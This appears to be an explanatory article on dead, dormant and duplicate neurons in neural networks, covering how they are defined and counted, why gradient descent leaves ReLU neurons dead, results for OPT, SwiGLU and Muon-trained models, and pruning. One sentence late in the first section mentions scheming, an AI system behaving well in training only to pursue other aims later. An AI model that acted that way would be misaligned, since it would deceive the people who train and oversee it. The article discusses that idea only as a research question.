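# Dead, dormant and duplicate neurons in trained networks

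## What makes a neuron dead, dormant or duplicate?

An artificial neural network is a large calculation made up of many small parts called neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and passes on one result. Training adjusts the weights to improve the network's answers. In many trained networks, some neurons contribute little or nothing, though the computer still does the arithmetic for them. A dead neuron gives no output on any input of a large dataset, a dormant neuron gives far weaker outputs than the rest of its layer, and a duplicate neuron repeats the work of another neuron in the same network. Researchers have counted such neurons in language models, image classifiers and deep reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, for example to play video games. They have not always used the same definitions.

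### One neuron and the block around it

A single neuron contributes

output = a · f(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of inputs and w is the list of incoming weights, one for each input. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results to get w·x, and adds a constant bias b to get the pre-activation, w·x + b. The activation function f turns the pre-activation into the neuron's activation, a single number. The neuron multiplies its list of outgoing weights a by the activation and adds the result to the layer's output.

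For example, a neuron might have w = (0.5, −1), b = 0.3 and a = (2, −1), with an f that replaces negative numbers with zero. On the input (3, 1), its pre-activation is 1.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, so it adds (1.6, −0.8) to the output. On the input (1, 2), its pre-activation is −1.2, so its activation is 0 and it adds nothing. A layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, sometimes plus a constant.

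In language models, these neurons sit in the feed-forward blocks of a transformer. A transformer alternates these blocks, which process each position in a text separately, with attention layers, which move information between positions. In the original transformer (*Attention Is All You Need*, 2017), each feed-forward block expanded 512 numbers into 2,048 hidden values and then shrank them back to 512. Each hidden value is one neuron, with its own incoming weights in the first weight matrix and outgoing weights in the second. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, study both sets of weights, since the incoming weights determine which inputs activate a neuron and the outgoing weights determine its effect on later layers.

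### Activation functions

The original transformer used the rectified linear unit (ReLU), f(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive pre-activations unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

Later models used smoother curves. *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU, also known as Swish, multiplies z by the logistic function of z, which runs from 0 to 1. Both behave much like ReLU when z is large and positive, but they give small negative numbers instead of zero when z is negative. At z = −1, GELU gives about −0.16 and SiLU about −0.27. At z = −5, SiLU still gives about −0.03, while GELU gives about −0.000001.

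Gated blocks add a second weighted sum. Each hidden value becomes f(g·x) × (u·x), where g and u are separate lists of incoming weights, so the block needs three weight matrices instead of two. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several of these blocks, with a third fewer hidden units to keep the total size equal. After 524,288 training steps, SwiGLU, the version with SiLU, reached a log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 1.636 on held-out text, against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. Model families such as PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen have since adopted SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). The Nemotron-3 architecture, on which *Training nGPT* (2026) builds, still uses the square of ReLU.

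The meaning of "never fires" depends on the activation function. For ReLU, it means that the neuron's output is always exactly zero. GELU, SiLU and SwiGLU rarely output exactly zero, so counting dead neurons requires choosing a cut-off.

### Gradient descent and weight decay

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, how the loss would respond to a tiny change in that weight, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

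new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small constant. Computing the exact gradient over millions of examples at every step is too slow, so the computer uses a random batch each time. This is stochastic gradient descent, and its steps are noisy.

Weight decay separately pulls weights towards zero. McInerney and Burke (2026) describe its classical form in *Investigating Statistical Inference and Covariate Effects in Shallow Neural Networks* as a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, excluding the bias terms. Recipes for language models usually subtract a small fraction of each weight directly at every step. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) used a weight decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.001 in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, so decay removed at most one ten-thousandth of each weight per step, in addition to the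 gradient update.

### Dead neurons and rarely firing neurons

Every count of dead neurons depends on a dataset and a threshold. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran the OPT models, which use ReLU, on more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from encyclopedia articles, code, court opinions, medical abstracts and other sources. They counted a neuron as dead if its activation was zero on every token. They noted that such a neuron could be "completely dead" or respond to a pattern so rare that it never came up. Cetin and colleagues counted a neuron as dead at a given training step if its activation was zero throughout that step's batch of just over one million tokens.

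Testing a neuron on 20 million tokens instead of one million makes a large difference. Suppose a neuron fires on average once in ten million tokens, at random. A test on one million tokens will miss it about 90% of the time, and a test on 20 million will still miss it about 14% of the time. Real text makes a miss more likely, because a rare topic tends to fill one document and be absent from thousands of others. If a neuron never fires in 20 million tokens, it probably fires less than about once or twice per ten million tokens of similar text, but some other input might still activate it. A small sample cannot distinguish a rarely firing neuron, which is active on a very small share of inputs, from a dead one.

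The same problem occurs in sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks trained to break a model's activations into simpler features. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that counts over a single batch are noisy because rare features often look dead, and uses windows of ten to fifty million tokens instead.

For gated units with smooth functions, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, analysed published models and counted a neuron as dead on a dataset if it met two conditions. Its typical activation had to be below 5% of the layer's median, and its rows of both incoming matrices had to have less than 1% of the average leverage. Leverage is the share of the optimizer's update that goes to a neuron. They chose these cut-offs because the same values picked out the dead neurons in their own training runs. A neuron that is dead by this definition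 activates very weakly and is barely updated, but its output need not be zero, so percentages from this work and from the OPT study measure different quantities.

### The dormancy score

Work on reinforcement learning uses a relative measure. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take the absolute value of a neuron's activation, average it over a set of inputs, and divide by the average of that figure across the layer:

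score = (neuron's mean absolute activation) ÷ (layer's average of the same figure)

A neuron is dormant at threshold τ (tau) if its score is at or below τ. Suppose a layer has four neurons with mean absolute activations of 2.0, 1.0, 0.98 and 0.02. The layer's average is 1.0, so dividing each activation by the average gives scores equal to the activations. The last neuron is dormant at τ = 0.025. No neuron is dormant at τ = 0, because each one is active on at least some inputs.

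Sokar and colleagues describe the scores as summing to 1 within a layer, but under their formula the scores average 1, as they do in this example. If they summed to 1, the average score in a layer of 512 neurons would be about 0.002, and nearly the whole layer would count as dormant at a threshold of τ = 0.025. Sokar and colleagues use τ = 0 in their first analyses, which in a ReLU network identifies exactly the neurons that are dead on the sample. Their later experiments mostly use τ = 0.1.

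Because the score is relative, one very active neuron can make others count as dormant without changing what they compute. The table shows the same layer with the first neuron a hundred times stronger.

| Neuron | Mean activation | Score | Mean activation, neuron 1 stronger | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 200 | 3.96 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.019 |
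| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

Three of the four neurons now fall below 0.025. The average also doesn't show how a neuron's activity is spread across inputs. A mean of 0.02 could come from a neuron that always outputs 0.02, or from one that outputs 20 on one input in a thousand and zero on the rest. The first is close to useless because a constant could replace it, but the second might be detecting something that matters. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) add in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* that the score becomes unreliable in networks with smoother activation functions or with normalization layers, which rescale activations. They propose scoring neurons by the size of their gradients instead.

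### Two kinds of duplicate

Two neurons are duplicates if their activations match on each input. Neurons 2 and 3 in the example have almost the same mean activation, but that does not make them duplicates, because they could fire on entirely different inputs. Researchers can look for duplicates by comparing neurons' weights or their activations.

If two neurons in the same layer have identical incoming weights and biases, their activations are identical on every input. Their joint contribution is (a₁ + a₂) · f(w·x + b), where a₁ and a₂ are their outgoing weights, so a single neuron with outgoing weights a₁ + a₂ can replace them exactly, even if a₁ and a₂ differ. With ReLU, the incoming weights can differ too. If the second neuron's incoming weights and bias are exactly double the first's, its activation is also double, and the first neuron can replace both if its outgoing weights are changed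 to a₁ + 2a₂. A gated unit has two sets of incoming weights, and in general both have to match. Two neurons that share only their outgoing weights push the output in the same direction but respond to different inputs, so they can't be merged this way.

Matching activations are weaker evidence of duplication than matching weights. Suppose the first two input numbers are equal throughout the dataset. A neuron that reads only the first and a neuron that reads only the second can then agree on every example, even though they put weight on different inputs, but they will differ once the two numbers do. The usual measure is the correlation between two neurons' activations over many tokens. Gurnee and colleagues computed it over 100 million tokens to match neurons between separately trained models, and the same calculation works within a single network. A correlation of 1 means that one activation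 is a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant, so the two neurons can be merged on that data. At a correlation of 0.9, one activation only partly predicts the other, and whether the difference matters depends on how later layers use it.

### Why an idle neuron still costs arithmetic

Dead neurons and exact duplicates are idle capacity, because the computer evaluates them on every pass through the network even though dropping or merging them would cause little or no change in the output. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Cetin and colleagues trained, each feed-forward block has 5,632 neurons between layers of width 2,048. Every neuron has two incoming rows and one outgoing row, each with 2,048 weights, so it needs 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 multiplications per token. A dead neuron needs just as many, because the computer has to form the weighted sum before it can determine that the activation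 is zero, and an ordinary dense matrix multiplication still multiplies the outgoing row by that zero.

The measured speeds bear this out. With ReLU, an average of only 911 of the 5,632 neurons were active on a given token, and the model processed 117.1 tokens per millisecond. With SiLU all 5,632 were active, and the speed was 116.5. Silencing five neurons in six bought half a percent. (Most of those silent neurons were not dead. They were off for that token and on for others.)

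Skipping the zeros is possible but often saves no time, because graphics processors run fastest on full, regular blocks of numbers. Standard routines for sparse matrices are often slower than dense multiplication even though they do far fewer operations. According to Evci (2018), in *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks*, sparse routines usually become faster than dense ones at about 90% zeros. Cetin and colleagues wrote special routines and added a training penalty that cut the average number of active neurons to 29. With more than 99% of the hidden values at zero, the speed rose by 17.9%. The same routines slowed down the model trained without the penalty.

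Another approach is to predict which neurons will matter for each token. In *Prox*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that in most of the SwiGLU models they tested, zeroing the 70% of hidden values with the smallest magnitude raised perplexity by less than 3%. But the exact magnitudes are available only after the heavy computation is done, so their method first computes an approximation that takes less arithmetic.

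A simpler remedy for a neuron that is idle on all inputs is to delete its rows, which makes the matrices smaller. Gradient descent does not do this because it changes only the numbers inside the matrices, and an engineer sets their dimensions before training starts.

Whether training removes idle neurons by itself matters to anyone who pays for computing power. It also matters for an argument about scheming, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training only to pursue other aims later. That argument assumes that training penalizes computation that does not help with the task, and idle neurons are a form of such computation that researchers can count.

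## How many neurons in language models never fire?

Published language models range from having no dead neurons to having more than 70% of a layer dead. Both extremes come from the OPT family, which Voita and colleagues examined. Reported figures for newer models are mostly lower, partly because researchers used different tests.

### The OPT models

Meta released OPT in 2022 so that outside researchers could study large language models directly. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, trained on roughly 180 billion tokens of mostly English text.

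Voita and colleagues studied OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters. Because these models use ReLU, the researchers only had to run text through each one and record which neurons ever gave a positive value. They loaded one layer at a time so that even the largest model could run on a single graphics processor. Their 20 million tokens included held-out text from sources OPT had trained on, such as Wikipedia, Hacker News and Reddit. They also included court opinions, medical abstracts and European Parliament proceedings, which were not among OPT's training sources.

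In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, which has 36,864 neurons per layer, more than 70% of the neurons output zero on every token. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the living neurons also fired least often.

The 350-million-parameter model was the only one with no dead neurons. It was also the only one that applies layer normalization after each attention and feed-forward block instead of before. Voita and colleagues think this explains the exception, but they did not train matched models to check. If they are right, size alone does not determine how many neurons never fire.

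### Do early layers run out of things to detect?

Voita and colleagues argue that dead neurons are concentrated in early layers because those layers have fewer features to detect. Early layers mostly detect shallow features, such as which word is present, so a wide layer can have separate neurons for each feature and still have some left over. Later layers deal with meaning and context, where possible distinctions far outnumber neurons, so few neurons can specialize and all of them stay in use. This explanation also fits the trend with size, since larger models have wider layers and so more neurons per feature.

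As evidence for specialization, they counted token detectors, which are neurons that respond to at most five tokens, fire at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appears, and owe at least 95% of their activity to those tokens. The tokens a neuron detects are usually different spellings of one word, for example with and without a capital letter. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 such neurons. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000, because each layer mostly detects tokens that the layers below it do not.

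So some neurons in early layers do have specialized roles, but it doesn't follow that the silent ones are silent because the layer has more neurons than it needs. If that were the reason, a narrower layer should have a smaller share of silent neurons. Wild and Anderson (2024) tested this in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*.

One six-layer ReLU transformer trained on web text had 32,768 neurons in each layer. At the end of training, only 13.3% of the neurons in its first layer fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens, compared with 95.6% in its last layer. The difference developed during training, since 97.0% of the first layer's neurons had fired on the first batch.

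On any single token, about 4% of the neurons in the first layer and 3% in the last were active, so the two layers look equally sparse. Over a whole batch, though, nearly every neuron in the last layer fired at least once, while in the first layer the same small group fired repeatedly.

In one run, Wild and Anderson's model was using 7,455 of its first-layer neurons, or 22.7%, at the end of training. They then trained a new model with 7,455 first-layer neurons, and cut each of the other layers to the number it had been using. The new model used only 1,364 of the 7,455, or 18.2%, though it should have used nearly all of them if the first model had kept only the neurons it needed. Its other layers also used about the same proportions of their neurons as before, and it performed substantially worse than the first model.

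This counts against the simplest reading of the leftover-neuron account. The proportion of neurons in use stayed roughly constant while the number in use fell by more than 80%, which would be odd if the limit were the number of features to detect. Something in the way these models train seems to silence a fixed share of the first layer, whatever its width. All six layers shrank at once, so the loss in performance could have come from any of them, and the experiment tested only one small architecture. But training settings also affected the share in use, which rose in the first layer from 13.3% to 37.4% when Wild and Anderson lowered the peak learning rate from 0.003 to 0.001.

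### Dead, or only rare?

Voita and colleagues argue that if the silent OPT neurons fire only on rare patterns, this would fit their account just as well, because the neurons would be even more specialized. Their sample still puts an upper limit on how often such a neuron could fire.

If a neuron fires on each token independently with probability p, the chance that it never fires in n tokens is about e^(−pn). This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a neuron that hasn't fired in n tokens has, with 95% confidence, a firing rate below 3/n (the "rule of three"). If it hasn't fired in 20 million tokens, the limit is 1.5 firings per 10 million tokens.

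A neuron that never fires in a large test may still have fired regularly during training, giving it repeated chances to learn. The training corpus was 9,000 times larger than the sample. A neuron at the limit, firing about once every 6.7 million tokens, would fire 27,000 times in one pass through the corpus's 180 billion tokens. Zhang and colleagues set their learning-rate schedule to run over 300 billion tokens, in which the neuron would fire 45,000 times. The 66-billion-parameter model processed 2 million tokens in each training step, so the neuron would have fired about once every three or four steps.

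The limit applies to a single neuron. A layer in which most neurons are silent supports a tighter one. If a large group of neurons each fired 1.5 times per 10 million tokens, 95% of them would have fired in the sample. For 70% of a layer to stay silent, even if every neuron in it belonged to such a group, each neuron's chance of staying silent, e^(−pn), must be at least 0.7. That makes pn at most 0.36 and p at most about 0.18 per 10 million tokens. Most of the silent neurons therefore can't be firing at rates near 1.5 per 10 million, but a neuron at 0.18 per 10 million would still fire about 3,200 times in one pass through the corpus.

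These limits are looser for neurons that respond to topics concentrated in a few documents. If the sample consisted of 20,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, it could miss a neuron tied to a topic that appears in fewer than about 1.5 documents in 10,000. At that rate, the training corpus could still contain 27,000 documents on the topic, and each might activate the neuron many times.

Some neurons that look dead may detect rare tokens that never occur in the sample, but there are too few tokens for this to explain much. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, the model already has detectors for more than 10,000 of them, and a single layer can hold over 25,000 dead neurons. Detectors for rare sequences of two or three tokens could be far more numerous, and this sample isn't enough to rule them out.

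A neuron may also look dead because it fires only at certain positions. Voita and colleagues found neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text. In a text of 2,048 tokens, a neuron that fires only at the first position is active on less than 0.05% of tokens. It would look dead in a sample of passages from the middles of documents, even though it fires in every document.

Wild and Anderson tested whether removing these neurons affects performance. At step 50,000 of a one-million-step training run, about 30% of their model's neurons were silent on the current batch. They forced those neurons to zero for the rest of training and found no statistical difference in accuracy. When they silenced the same share of neurons at random, performance collapsed.

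Not firing in a batch of 8,192 tokens is only weak evidence that a neuron is dead. By the rule of three, such a neuron could still fire as often as once in 2,700 tokens, so the masked group probably included some neurons that fire rarely. Removing the group did no measurable harm to average accuracy, but that average would hardly change if a removed neuron helped with only one uncommon subject.

The result also depends on when neurons are tested. In the last layer of Wild and Anderson's model, 12.2% of neurons were silent on the first training batch but active by the end. They conclude that silence at the very start of training is weak evidence that a neuron can be removed, but silence a little later is strong evidence.

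Testing units repeatedly is a more direct way to distinguish those that fire rarely from those that are dead. For sparse autoencoders, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* defines a recovery rate, the share of units silent throughout one window of 10,000 training steps that fire in the next. This rate would be zero if all the silent units were dead, but units that fire rarely would keep it above zero. A count over a single sample, like the OPT count, cannot measure recovery.

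### Counts by activation function

The OPT study covers only ReLU, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, extended the count to models with smoother activation functions. They mainly studied quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, and found that it doesn't kill neurons. In the first block of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead at 16 bits per weight and 23.43% at 4 bits.

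Singh and Sajjad compared models by recording activations in the first, middle and last blocks of each on five datasets of short tasks, including reading questions, online comments and film reviews. They counted a neuron in OPT as dead if its output was exactly zero on every input. For the other models, they counted a neuron as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. The table gives their results at 16-bit precision.

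| Model | Activation function | First block | Middle block | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU, gated | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B and 7B | SiLU, gated | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

OPT and Phi-2 also have dead neurons near the input and almost none in later layers. The other models have practically none in any layer. Singh and Sajjad hypothesize that SiLU is the reason, but three features of the comparison make this hard to confirm.

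The threshold is stricter for SiLU than for GELU because SiLU's negative outputs return to zero more slowly. GELU's output is within 0.1 of zero once the pre-activation falls below about −1.5, whereas SiLU's does so only below about −3.5. A neuron whose pre-activation stays around −2 would count as dead in Phi-2 and alive in Llama, though its output barely changes in either model. This difference could explain some of the gap between 21.51% and 0.05%, but estimating how much would require the distribution of pre-activations.

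All the SiLU models are also gated. Singh and Sajjad measured the output of the activation function before it is multiplied by the second weighted sum. A neuron whose second sum is always close to zero contributes almost nothing but can still be counted as alive. A neuron can also be wrongly counted as dead if a large second sum amplifies its small activation.

The models also differ in training data, size and recipe, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the activation function. It covers only three blocks per model, which is a small sample. In OPT-6.7B the share falls from 23% in the first block to a quarter of a percent in the middle one, and the blocks in between could lie anywhere in that range or above it.

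Researchers still train language models with ReLU, and these models still have silent neurons. Cetin and colleagues trained a gated ReLU model with a penalty on activity, and more than 30% of its neurons went silent, meaning they did not fire in a test of about one million tokens.

### Models trained with Muon

Newer evidence shows that networks with smooth, gated activation functions can still have dead neurons. The evidence concerns Muon, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into weight updates) that developers have increasingly adopted for large language models since 2024. Muon evens out the strength of an update across directions in weight space, but in matrices with more rows than columns it can leave some neurons with persistently tiny updates.

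Dewulf and colleagues first saw the problem in a 340-million-parameter transformer they trained with SwiGLU blocks. They measured each neuron's leverage, its share of the optimizer's update. Under Muon, the neurons split into two groups, one with leverage near the average and one with leverage near zero, which they counted as dead. The same split appeared when they replaced SwiGLU with the square of ReLU. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B both predate Muon, so their low counts may be due as much to their optimizer as to SiLU.

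They then looked for the same thing in two published models. Rnj-1, from Essential AI, has 8.3 billion parameters and uses gated GELU blocks throughout. Laguna-XS.2 has 33.4 billion parameters and uses an ordinary dense feed-forward block only in its first layer. Each later layer uses a mixture of experts, which contains many small feed-forward blocks and sends each token to a few of them.

Dewulf and colleagues froze each model's weights and ran 1,000 training-style steps on each of four datasets, accumulating gradients as Muon would. Every 100 steps, they classified a neuron as dead if its leverage was below 1% of the average and its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median.

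The activation condition is needed because small gradients don't always indicate a dead neuron. A well-trained neuron can also receive them, because there is little left to correct. The researchers found neurons with low leverage and large activations in Rnj-1's later layers, and this condition excludes them from the count.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Dead in Rnj-1 (of 524,288) | Dead in Laguna-XS.2, first layer (of 8,192) |
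|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | educational web pages | 5,633 | 2,341 |
| Nemotron-CC v2 | high-quality web pages | 5,628 | 2,340 |
| Nemotron-CC-Code | code | 5,626 | 2,340 |
| UltraData-Math | mathematics | 5,627 | 2,338 |

In Rnj-1, just over 1% of neurons are dead. Most of these are in the early layers, and beyond layer ten less than 0.1% of the neurons in any layer are dead. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28.5% of the neurons in the first layer are dead, close to the shares in the first blocks of OPT-6.7B and Phi-2, although the tests differ. Dewulf and colleagues found no dead neurons in the experts. They had predicted this because the experts' incoming matrices have more columns than rows, and Muon spreads its updates evenly over matrices of that shape.

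The number of dead neurons was nearly identical across datasets, and in both models at least 99.7% of the neurons that were dead on one dataset were dead on all four. This helps answer a question the OPT study left open, whether many of these neurons are specialists. Specialists would be dead on some datasets but not others. For example, a neuron that responds to programming syntax would be inactive on mathematics and web pages but active on code. In Rnj-1, the overlap leaves fewer than twenty neurons that could be specialists in one of these kinds of text.

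The overlap is good evidence that the inactive neurons do not specialize in code or mathematics. It is weaker evidence that they do not respond to something rare in all four datasets, because the activation condition uses an average, which can hide a rare strong response. Text in an uncommon language might also activate some neurons that stayed inactive on all four datasets.

Dewulf and colleagues call their survey of published models "preliminary verification". The developers have not released the training data, so the survey uses the four datasets as a substitute. It also examines models only after training, whereas the researchers' definition of a dead neuron requires small gradients and small updates throughout training. A different cut-off could change the totals, but it would be unlikely to change the agreement between datasets.

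According to *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), an entire expert in a mixture-of-experts model can be dead on one corpus and active on another, depending on the kinds of text each corpus covers. A count on a single dataset would group such an expert with Rnj-1's dead neurons, and only testing on a different dataset would distinguish them.

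## Why does a neuron die, and why does gradient descent not revive it?

A ReLU neuron dies when training lowers its pre-activation below zero on every input. It then stays dead, because gradient descent changes a weight only if a tiny change in that weight would change the loss, and tiny changes to a dead neuron's weights do not. Smoother activation functions reduce this problem, but some neurons that use them still receive updates too small to matter.

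### The gradients of a ReLU neuron

Let z = w·x + b be the pre-activation and h = f(z) the activation, so that the neuron adds a × h to its layer's output. Let d be a list that gives, for each number in that output, how fast the loss rises as the number rises. For a single input, the chain rule gives these gradients:

- outgoing weights: h × d
- bias: (a·d) × f′(z)
- incoming weights: (a·d) × f′(z) × x

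Here f′(z) is the slope of the activation function at z, and a·d is the rate at which the loss rises with the neuron's activation.

ReLU has a slope of 1 where z is positive and 0 where z is negative. The gradients for the bias and the incoming weights include this slope as a factor, and the gradient for the outgoing weights includes the activation. On an input where z is negative, the slope and the activation are both zero. The network's error enters the gradients only through d, which is multiplied by one of these zeros, so all the gradients are exactly zero however large the error is.

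Gradient descent averages these gradients over a batch. A neuron that is silent on most inputs, as is normal in a ReLU network, can still learn from the few on which it fires, but one that is silent on all inputs has an average gradient of zero.

### One oversized step

Suppose a neuron has one input x between 0 and 1, an incoming weight w = 1, a bias b = −0.5 and an outgoing weight a = 2. It fires whenever x is above 0.5. On a training example with x = 0.8, its pre-activation is 0.3 and it adds 0.6 to the output.

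Suppose that the loss is half the squared error and that the output on this example is 2.5 too high. Then d = 2.5 and a·d = 5, so the gradient for the bias is 5. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new bias is −0.5 − 0.5 × 5 = −3. (The same step would also lower w, which would make matters worse. Holding w at 1 keeps the arithmetic simple.)

The pre-activation is now x − 3, which lies between −3 and −2 for every possible input. The neuron is therefore dead, and because all its gradients are zero, further steps of plain gradient descent will not change its weights.

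The step went too far because the gradient measures the slope only at the starting point. The slope was 5 there, but it shrank to 3.8 as the bias approached −0.8, where the neuron stopped firing on this example and the loss stopped depending on the bias. The remaining 2.2 of the step did not change the loss on this example, but it stopped the neuron from firing on all the others. With a learning rate of 0.05, the bias would have moved to −0.75. The neuron would still have fired on inputs above 0.75, so later examples in that range could have pushed the bias back up.

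The dead neuron would fire again only if its bias rose above −1. A neuron with a bias of −0.5 might be very useful to the network, but this doesn't affect the gradient at a bias of −3, which depends only on the loss very close to that point.

### What can still revive the neuron

Changes elsewhere in the network can revive a dead neuron. If earlier layers start to send it inputs above 3, the pre-activation x − 3 becomes positive for those inputs, and the neuron starts learning again. Earlier layers keep changing because they receive gradients through the live neurons. They receive none through the dead one, because that gradient also contains f′(z), which is zero. The revival is therefore a side effect of changes that lowered the loss in other ways.

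Some neurons stay dead no matter how earlier layers change. Many networks normalize a layer's input x, which can fix its length at some value R. The weighted sum w·x can then never exceed R times the length of w, so a neuron whose bias is below the negative of that product cannot fire on any input. A neuron with no bias always has some possible inputs that would activate it.

Leftover momentum might also revive a dead neuron. Most optimizers move weights along a running average of recent gradients, so a weight keeps moving for a while after its gradient drops to zero. If the average keeps 90% of its value at each step, the later moves add up to nine times the last one (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on). In the example, the bias would drift from −3 to about −25. These moves all point the same way as the fatal step, so they lower the pre-activation further on every input that the step silenced.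 They can revive the neuron only if they raise the pre-activation on an input where it was already silent before that step.

Weight decay also acts on a dead neuron, because it shrinks weights without needing a gradient.

### How often dead filters recover in image classifiers

In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) followed dead neurons through training, mainly in ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The neurons in this network are 3,904 filters. Each filter applies the same incoming weights at every position in the image, so it has one activation per position. They defined a filter as dead if its activations were zero at every position for the entire training set. In practice they checked 512 training images, which gave nearly the same count.

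The number of dead filters rose sharply early in training, fluctuated a little and then levelled off. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues suggest that filters stop dying because a large network can eventually fit its whole training set, so the loss approaches zero, the gradients shrink, and the steps become too small to kill more filters.

With the Adam optimizer, over 99% of the filters that died stayed dead. With stochastic gradient descent with momentum, about 75% were still dead at the end of training. Most revivals happened when the schedule suddenly cut the learning rate, and most of the revived filters died again soon afterwards.

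These percentages may overstate how permanent death is. Each is the number of filters that were dead both earlier and now, divided by the size of the smaller of the two dead sets. If 100 filters had died and 50 had since revived, with no new deaths, the overlap would be 50 out of 50, or 100%. These runs also included a penalty that pushes filters towards inactivity.

A more direct test supports the same conclusion. The researchers trained some networks while deleting each filter as soon as it died, and trained others with dead filters left in place, where they could revive. The final accuracies differed by no more than the usual variation between runs, so any revived filters had no detectable effect on accuracy.

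### Why noise kills more neurons than it revives

The gradient from a random batch equals the gradient over the full training set plus noise. This noise randomly shifts a live neuron's weights at every step, and can push them to values where the neuron outputs zero on every training example. The neuron is then dead. Its gradient is zero on every example, so the noise is also zero and the random shifts stop.

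Dufort-Labbé and colleagues use a simple model of neuron death, in which a point moves at random along a line and stops permanently if it reaches zero. If the point starts at distance s from zero and the learning rate is η, the chance that it is still moving after t steps is the chance that a standard normal variable lies within s/√(ηt) of zero. With s = 1 and ηt = 1, the chance is 68%. Quadrupling the learning rate lowers it to 38%, and at ηt = 100 it is 8%. Given enough time, every point stops. Real neurons are more likely to survive than the model predicts, because it leaves out the part of the gradient that keeps a useful neuron working.

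To test whether noise alone can kill neurons, the researchers used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a small network with layers of 100, 300 and 10 neurons. At each step they subtracted the gradient over all the images from the gradient for one image, and updated the weights with the difference. This removed the learning signal and left only the noise. Some neurons still died.

A further experiment added artificial Gaussian noise to the weight updates. When only live neurons received the noise, dead neurons accumulated. When all neurons received it, far fewer accumulated, because the noise also moved the weights of dead neurons and revived some of them. So dead neurons accumulate largely because ordinary training noise reaches only live neurons.

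### Training settings that raise the death rate

If noise kills neurons, noisier training should kill more of them. The noise in a single step grows in proportion to the learning rate and shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so cutting the batch from 128 images to 32 doubles it. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues trained ResNet-18 for a fixed number of steps and found that higher learning rates and smaller batches both produced more dead filters. Wild and Anderson found that more of their transformer's first layer was in use after they lowered the peak learning rate.

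Regularization, a penalty on large weights, adds a steady pull on top of the noise. It is especially likely to silence neurons in networks that normalize pre-activations before applying ReLU. The normalization gives each filter's pre-activations mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. With a scale of 0.1 and an offset of −0.5, a filter fires only when its normalized value is above 5, which almost never happens. A penalty that shrinks the scales therefore silences any filter with a negative offset.

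Wider networks had a larger share of dead filters, although the number of live filters also grew. Adam killed more filters than stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Adam divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, which is tiny for a weight that has barely been moving. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues hypothesize that one unusually noisy batch can then shift that weight as far as a strong, consistent gradient would, and kill the neuron.

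### What pruning dead filters saves

The same researchers used these findings to design a pruning method, Demon Pruning. It encourages filters to die by adding a little noise to the live ones and by raising and then lowering a penalty on the scales. It deletes the dead filters during training. They tested it on ResNet-50, a larger classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

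| Network | Filters removed | Weights removed | Test accuracy | Arithmetic per image | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | none | none | 74.98% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate pruning | 53.5% | 79.4% | 72.21% | 58% | 88% |
| Heavy pruning | 68.5% | 89.7% | 67.76% | 41% | 69% |

Removing more than half of the filters cut the arithmetic by 42% and lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The best competing method that removes whole filters reached 71.45% accuracy with a similar share of weights removed, but cut the arithmetic slightly less. RigL, which removes individual weights, kept 75.10% accuracy at 80% sparsity, but ordinary hardware gains little from the zeros it scatters through the matrices. On the other networks and settings tested, the speed-up in training reached 3.56 times. *DNR-Pruning* (Wang and Jiang, 2025) also uses dying neurons to compress convolutional networks.

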